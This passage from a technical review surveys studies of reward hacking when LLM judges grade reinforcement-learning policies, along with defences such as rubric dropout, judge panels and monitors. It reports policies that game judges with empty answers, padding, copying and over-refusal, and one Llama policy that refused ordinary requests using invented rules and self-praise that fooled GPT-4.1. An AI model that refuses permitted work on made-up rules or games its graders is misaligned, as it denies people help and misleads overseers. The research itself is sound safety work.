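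The study used 14 kinds of answers that contain no real mathematics, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. Its judges could see the correct answer to each problem, and some still accepted many of these empty answers. But the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote only 19 of them in 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on a mixture in which about a quarter of the examples were empty answers. In control runs without seeding, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps.

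The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6 of these runs, and the highest frequency in the policy's outputs in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers seeded two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure disagreed with one of the other measures. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure every time. These results show that exposure can rank flaws that a policy already has some tendency to exploit. They don't show whether a policy would come up with such patterns by itself.

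A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven policies exploited the judge on hard problems and none did on easy ones. This is consistent with the effect of group normalisation, which gave an accepted wrong answer about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

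When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won an earlier run, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same pattern won as before. But exposure predicts only which flaw is exploited first. Once one pattern fills most of a group, any pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain an advantage over it and replace it.

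### Measuring new mistakes

In rubric training, the policy can win undeserved credit on some criteria while it improves on others. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues calculate an exploitation rate every 25 steps. It is the share of newly won credit, weighted by importance, that the whole reference panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge gives credit now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if every panel member rejects that credit. Credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as a mistake, so the true rate of mistakes could be higher.

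Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of two judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

| Judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

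Part of the rise may come from how the rate is defined. Some verdicts switch back and forth between checkpoints, and a wrong credit counts as new each time it returns. As the policy runs out of real improvements, these returning mistakes make up more of the new credit, even if the policy has stopped changing. But scores on HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training, point to a real decline. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with GPT-OSS-120B it was still rising at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed nearly the same course under GPT-4o-mini.

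The researchers had a language model describe why each of 53,447 credits was wrong, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds of mistake:

- **Partial fulfilment (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer provides only some. An answer might name one warning sign of bleeding when the criterion asks for three.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge credits a statement that the answer never makes. It might read "be careful with ibuprofen" as a warning about bleeding.
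- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, though the study didn't test this.

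### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also exploit a judge that applies its rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

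The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect the panel rated. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding undesirable content or getting facts right. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

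This evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric could also be wrong, for instance if they undervalue thorough medical answers. But it weakens the case for using HealthBench as an outside check. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of content, so a longer answer can score higher there while getting worse overall. A better judge still limited the decline in overall quality, which was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and about one point with GPT-OSS-120B.

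Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents show the same problem in a simpler form. Developers can reward such a system for faithfulness, meaning the share of its sentences that a small checking model finds supported by the documents. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, point out that copying is an easy way to raise this share. If $\rho$ is the proportion of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the proportions of copied and self-written sentences that have support, the reward is

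$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

In one human-labelled dataset, 98.1% of copied sentences were supported, compared with 87.8% of self-written ones. A model could therefore gain about ten points by copying everything, without becoming more reliable in what it writes itself. This gain would not depend on checker errors, because the copied sentences are supported.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, then tried two common defences: a penalty for moving away from the reference model and a penalty for copying.

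| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With reference-model penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

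A sentence counts as empty if the checker would accept it based on the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Both penalties stopped the increase in copying, but the policy moved to other ways of avoiding unsupported claims. With the copying penalty, it refused to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

GRPO made the problem worse by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Among the sentences whose probability changed, it raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, close to the 75.5% for self-written sentences that were properly supported. Pham and colleagues instead gave each sentence its own advantage, and credited only sentences that were self-written, informative and supported. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported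 ones rose by 46%. However, two language-model judges rated the complete answers only about as good as the untrained model's.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons in writing before scoring. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen judges on answers it had scored. Some learned to give a score from 0 to 9 directly, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training Llama and Qwen policies.

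Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason earned close to the maximum score from that judge, while its score from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference model did not prevent it either, and neither did giving the judge a rubric written by the reference judge.

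Policies trained with reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the reference judge, the usual test of success, and their scores rose most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But one Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and add text praising its own response. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found this pattern in all of them.

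The same answers misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, which was higher than Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against such answers did not solve the problem.

The reference judge may have been especially vulnerable because the training judge had learned to reason by imitating it. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning to imitate, the resulting policies again scored poorly with the reference judge. GPT-4.1 was also misled, so the weakness was not limited to the reference judge and the judges trained on its reasoning. But GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and judges from other companies might have been harder to mislead. In this experiment, the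 weaker judges' failures were easier to detect because they showed up in the reference judge's scores, whereas someone had to read the answers to discover what the reasoning judges had rewarded.

Agreement with the reference judge before training gave no warning of any of this.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge (alpha × 100) | Policies' later scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
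| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubric | 89.7 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that check medical claims. The distribution of a checker's verdicts during training, rather than its accuracy on held-out examples, determined whether it gave a useful training signal. A checker that gives nearly every answer the same verdict provides almost nothing to learn from.

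### Stopping early and screening answers

If the reference judge's score peaks and then falls, the developer can keep the checkpoint that scored highest. The developer can't identify that checkpoint from the training judge's score, which was highest at or near the end in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. However, grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive.

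They propose a cheaper signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the program then measures how probable the same answers would be without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\bigl[\log\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the policy assigns, averaged per token. The difference is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with it. Within each run, the difference correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. But it can't measure anything the rubric omits. With the stronger judge, the difference was still improving at the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

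Training logs can also show when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different stages of training and looks for features that have become more common. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but had no information about which bias the researchers had added. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the start of exploitation in five of the six exploited runs and 82 steps late in the other. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six.

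Some developers screen answers before rewarding them. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to work through long documents, found frequent reward hacking in early experiments. It added checks for hedging, ambiguity, unusual tokens and excessive length, and withheld the reward for correct formatting from answers that failed. It also scored its reported results with a larger judge than the one used in training. Both judges were Qwen3 models, though, so they may share some weaknesses. Combining judges has a similar limit, since *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a panel does not remove doubts that its members share.

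### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A fixed template that satisfies "well organised" earns credit for it only on steps that keep that criterion. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

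The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy with no dropout and with about half the criteria removed. ResearchQA is a set of research questions with rubrics.

| Test | Dropout | Best score at any step | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

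Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both tests, the best policy without dropout scored higher than the late policies with it, so a developer who can identify the peak would do better by stopping there than by relying on dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford a reference judge during training. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the two-point gain on HealthBench-Hard could be chance. The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes tested.

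Why the method works is unclear. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one from a single criterion worth 4 and the other from four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from answers that depend on one criterion, which may make it learn shortcuts more slowly. But this noise averages out over many steps, and Yang and colleagues offer the explanation only as an intuition.

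On HealthBench-Hard, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores late in training at or above those without dropout, while dropping 60% gave slightly lower ones. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, a published method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its average score late in training was 27.0, lower than with no intervention, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

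## Training runs that test what a model takes over from its judge

A judge marks only the answers to training questions, but its errors may also affect how the policy answers new ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs that examined this. The runs used GRPO to teach two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run had 750 training questions and about 750 separate test questions.

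### Why the judges had to be strict

An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader is more likely than not to accept the answer. The graders included an answer key and five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. These judges received only the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct.

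At the usual threshold of 50%, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer almost everything. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with this judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

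A judge that strict has to reject many correct answers. On one of the question sets, PopQA, about 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones. At this setting, Qwen3.5-9B accepted only answers to which it gave a more than 98% chance of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance.

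### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

Before training, Llama correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions about capitals of former states, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on 270 other former states. It had known 187 of the capitals before training, and afterwards it said "I don't know" to 98% of those, including the capitals of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It refused only 1% of questions about the capitals of 65 present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the refused cases, so it still knew most of the answers.

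Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When an answer key randomly rejected enough correct answers to cause the same amount of abstention, Llama refused to answer about half of the questions about capitals of former states.

To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the Qwen judge with a fixed list of its rejections and edited only those twelve entries. The list came from a milder setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all twelve answers were marked as accepted (0% to 13% across three runs), and 90% when all twelve were marked as rejected (79% to 100% across three runs).

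They repeated the test with a stricter list, copied from the judge Mistral-Nemo.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and Llama's two runs with no rejections gave 9% and 54%. The increase from top to bottom is still much larger than that variation.

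The policies were often more extreme than their judges. The strict OLMo-2 judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, and the policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward encourages this when a policy can recognise the type of question but can't predict the verdict on a particular answer. Such a policy gets the most reward by always abstaining on types where the judge accepts fewer than half of its answers and always answering the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because rejecting only four of the twelve answers made Llama refuse 85% of the questions about capitals.

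### Errors about single answers

Wrongly accepted answers had a much more local effect. The policy memorised them but seldom made related mistakes on other questions. Judges accepted wrong answers from the policies they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule that no policy could work out. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

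The table shows how much of each error's effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

| Error in the reward | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects correct answers because the judge is strict | 0.17–0.27 |
| Usually accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

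A policy picks up a judge's error if the error depends on something the policy can detect in a new question or reproduce in a new answer. Rewarding length is one such error, because lengthening an answer requires no knowledge of the subject.

A grader's knowledge of which individual answers were correct also had little effect on how policies handled new questions. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and made it abstain on the questions where those answers agreed least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and policies trained with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 0.3 points above it. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

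### Why the usual measures missed the loss

Strict judges changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they had known before training, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. Overall accuracy and abstention rates therefore did not reveal the change in which questions were refused.

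When a model starts refusing a small category of questions, the drop in its average reward can also be too small to notice. Llama could correctly answer 11 PopQA test questions about capitals of former states. Refusing one of these lowers its reward from 1 to 0.5, so refusing all 11 among 750 questions lowers the average by only 0.7 points out of 100.

The effect extended beyond former capitals to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions of this type whose answers they had been sure of, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance suggest looking for such categories before training by having the judge grade answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each type of question.

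A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. At the 35% setting, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the resulting policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew. The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also did in 76–88% of cases.

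### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Yue and Vance avoided most of the loss by using no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 of them matched, the program treated the shared answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Averaged across the two models and three question sets, the resulting policies scored 0.2 points lower than those trained with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). They refused to answer 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

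The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. On the TriviaQA question set, Qwen's majority answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, and its policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 votes removed this difference, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right vote threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also preserved the capitals and scored 2.0 points higher than the majority method on average, so a much stronger judge is still useful if the developer can afford it.

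### Tasks without an option to abstain

Egashira and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. The option to abstain helps explain the difference. Suppose the correct answer is "Rome", and the policy answers "Rome" six times out of eight and "I don't know" twice. If the judge rejects "Rome", the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answers get −0.58. If it accepts "Rome", both signs reverse. Without the abstentions, rejecting every answer would give the policy nothing to learn from.

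In safety training, too, a model can refuse any request. Yue and Vance prepared a test with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests, but did not train a policy because the judges' wrong rejections were not concentrated in particular categories. In advice or summaries, a policy might respond to a judge's doubts by hedging or leaving things out, but the study doesn't test this.

The finding that single errors stay local may also depend on the penalty for moving away from the untrained model. Training changed 8–17% of answers to new questions with the penalty and 22–94% without it.

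### Whether better judgements train better policies

A judge that scores better on fixed answers doesn't always train a better policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested the value of calibration by comparing their company's calibrated judge with an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. A calibrated judge's probabilities match how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

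During training, the calibrated judge's probabilities had an average error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the ordinary judge 52%. A small Qwen model that solved 72.2% of test problems before training reached 76.8% with the calibrated judge and 75.5% with the ordinary one. With one run each, this 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant. One reason the difference was small is that in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking couldn't help.

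Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the format of the judgement in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They evaluated each trained model on two tests, graded by the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which gave 16 comparisons for each change of format.

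| Change of format | Test comparisons won | Settings with fewer tied rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Giving the verdict before the critique instead of after it | 12 of 16, with 2 draws | 2 of 8 |
| Judging all criteria in one call instead of separately | 6 of 16 | 1 of 8 |

Ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons overall, which is weak evidence in their favor because a coin toss would do at least as well 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, although they lowered the judge's accuracy on fixed answers in all four settings. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, since a rating of 7 earns partial credit when the reference is 8. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings improved accuracy in three of four settings but won only three of eight comparisons. Higher accuracy therefore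 did not go with better training results for either judge.

Giving the verdict before the critique was also best or tied for best in 12 of 16 settings when the comparison included a format with no critique, including all eight settings with the weaker judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That could explain why the verdict should come first, but not why asking for a critique afterwards did better than asking for none. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so that advantage must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

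GPT-OSS-120B also checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, the critique and verdict agreed more often when the judge gave the verdict first. This agreement is weak evidence that the critique gives the real reason for the verdict, because a judge that has already stated a verdict can write a critique to fit it.

### Tied rewards

Two answers with the same reward get the same advantage, so the policy can't learn which is better. In the warfarin example, two of the 28 possible pairs of answers were tied. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' runs with true-or-false verdicts, ties made up 26–38% of pairs. Ratings can separate answers that meet the same criteria to different degrees, which may explain why ratings worked better with the stronger judge.

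Training can almost stop if only perfect answers earn a reward, because nearly all answers may then tie at zero. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 21 of 6,000 answers earned a reward under this rule. Answers with rubric scores of about 0.9 received zero, just as useless answers did. With graded rewards, 62% of answers earned something, and the policy improved steadily.

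Breaking ties doesn't always help. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on hard mathematics problems and gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before their first error. This supplied a signal in the 42–51% of groups with no correct answer, but the policy solved 75.7% of test problems, only slightly more than the 75.3% solved when the answer key was the only reward. In the format study, giving the verdict before the critique improved most results even though it usually produced more ties.

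Group normalisation can also magnify the small differences that break ties. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes an extreme case in which the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. If only one answer in a group contains a named item, that answer gets the same advantage whether one person or all 40 named the item. Training with this reward became unstable for one model but not for another, whose run also controlled answer length, so the instability is a worst case.

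*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found more ties on scientific questions (20.6% of answer pairs) than on medical ones (5.8%). Weighting the criteria differently lowered these figures to 19.1% and 3.6%.

### One rubric, five judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five judges, keeping the rubrics and training method the same. GPT-4o-mini graded the trained models' answers to HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, later graded some of the same answers.

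| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | Not given | 1,610 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | Not given |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | Not given | 4,742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 |

The policies trained with the best and worst judges scored 0.043 apart, slightly more than the 0.039 that training with the worst judge added to the untrained score. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek as judges appear equally good when GPT-4o-mini grades them, but DeepSeek's is clearly ahead when GLM grades them. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have been too generous in grading the policy trained on its own judgments.

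Larger judges weren't reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B led to a slightly higher score than Qwen3-235B, which is about twice its size. *QUBRIC* (2026) also found a 32-billion-parameter judge competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model.

### Why answers grow longer

Answers grew much longer under several judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained policy's answers reached 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. This policy beat the untrained model when it could write up to 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored lower than the untrained model (0.208 versus 0.266), probably because the limit cut most of its answers short.

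*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives two reasons why answers grow longer during training: a longer answer is likely to cover more of the rubric, and judges tend to favour length anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues found some support for the first reason. Their policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers met more of the criteria that required particular content. Length was almost unrelated to success on criteria about what to avoid. These are correlations, so they don't show how much of the growth the rubric caused.

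The choice of judge also affects response length. In *QUBRIC*, a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses than the other judges did, and the policy trained with it reached the maximum length more often.

Longer answers aren't necessarily a fault. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics runs, average length rose from 837 to 1,049 tokens with the answer key as the reward, and to 1,056 with the calibrated judge. An answer key gives no credit for length, so the extra reasoning probably helped the policy solve problems.

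A length penalty can work where longer answers are unwanted. Liu, Harrington and colleagues added one to training with GPT-4o-mini, which reduced the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters. On a sample of 1,000 questions with the 1,024-token limit, the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. *Training AI Co-Scientists* instead set a strict length limit on the final answer but allowed unlimited reasoning before it.

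### Two judges instead of one

Averaging two judges' scores doesn't necessarily improve on the better judge. With the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores as the reward, the policy scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that the judges achieved separately. If the judges' errors have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average's error is

$$\frac{v_1+v_2+2\rho\sqrt{v_1v_2}}{4}$$

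If two judges' errors are independent, the average of their scores is less accurate than the better judge's score alone when the other judge's error variance is more than three times as large. If the errors correlate at 0.42, this threshold falls to about 1.9 times.

RaRE, a method by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, combines two changes, one of which removes disputed answers from the update. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than 30% of the scale, RaRE replaces its reward with the mean reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so the answer's advantage is zero.

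The other change gives more weight to the more confident judge. The program reads the probability that judge $j$ assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, and calculates the mean $E_j$ and variance $\text{Var}_j$. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average of the two means.

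| Judges | Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Average, disputed answers dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The combined method also scored highest when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers, with 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge. It led by 41.2% to 40.6% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test with an answer key, but that difference was not statistically significant.

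The size of the gain is uncertain because small changes in the method had large effects. With the threshold for a dispute at 30% of the scale, the validation score was 0.365. Lowering the threshold to 25% reduced the score to 0.235, below the untrained model's score on the full test, and raising it from 30% to 35% reduced the score to 0.337. This suggests that repeating a run could also change the score considerably.

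In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the answers dropped because the judges disagreed. One rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy's answer was that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Dropping such an answer prevents a wrong acceptance from reinforcing it, but also removes the penalty that the stricter judge would have given. Losing that penalty matters if only one judge detects a safety problem.

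In one test, filtering by itself raised the score only slightly, from 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini alone to 0.342 when GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped to identify disputes.

### Separate errors and shared errors

RaRE's gain and the failed majority vote are compatible if each judge's error consists of a part $s$ that the judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. For two judges,

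$$\text{error of the average}=s+\frac{u_1+u_2}{2},\qquad \text{disagreement}=u_1-u_2$$

Averaging the judges' scores reduces the errors they don't share, and large disagreements reveal some of those errors. A shared error stays in the average but causes no disagreement, so a filter based on disagreement can't detect it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point for panels of any size. DeepSeek often did not share GPT-4o-mini's leniency, but the judges largely shared their doubts about former capitals, so outvoting a single judge did not help there.

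Shared errors also limit what extra judges can add. If the errors of $K$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. By this formula, six such judges are worth 1.9 votes, and the study's own estimate was 1.88. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about two votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

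Weaker judges can be useful in a panel if their mistakes differ from those of the stronger judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to the six leading ones raised the panel's value from 1.88 to 3.83 independent votes. These figures come from one benchmark, and judges that are independent on average can still share a doubt about a particular subject.

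A panel of judges might also reduce the loss of a category by making extreme strictness unnecessary. Yue and Vance found that a vote of five judges separated right from wrong answers better than any of the five did alone. They calculated that a looser vote, accepting as many wrong answers as single judges did at the 50% setting, would have rejected two of the twelve former capitals for one model and four for the other, compared with four to eight for the single judges. They did not train a policy with the looser vote.

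## What developers have reported from their own training

Most of the training experiments described so far used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters and ran for a few hundred steps. Developers' own reports can show whether similar effects occur in the much larger models they release. These reports are weaker evidence about causes, because a company seldom repeats a full training run with one thing changed. They also can't show how common a problem is, because companies choose which problems to write about. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria, but notes that companies often only partly document these practices.

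### Goblins in ChatGPT

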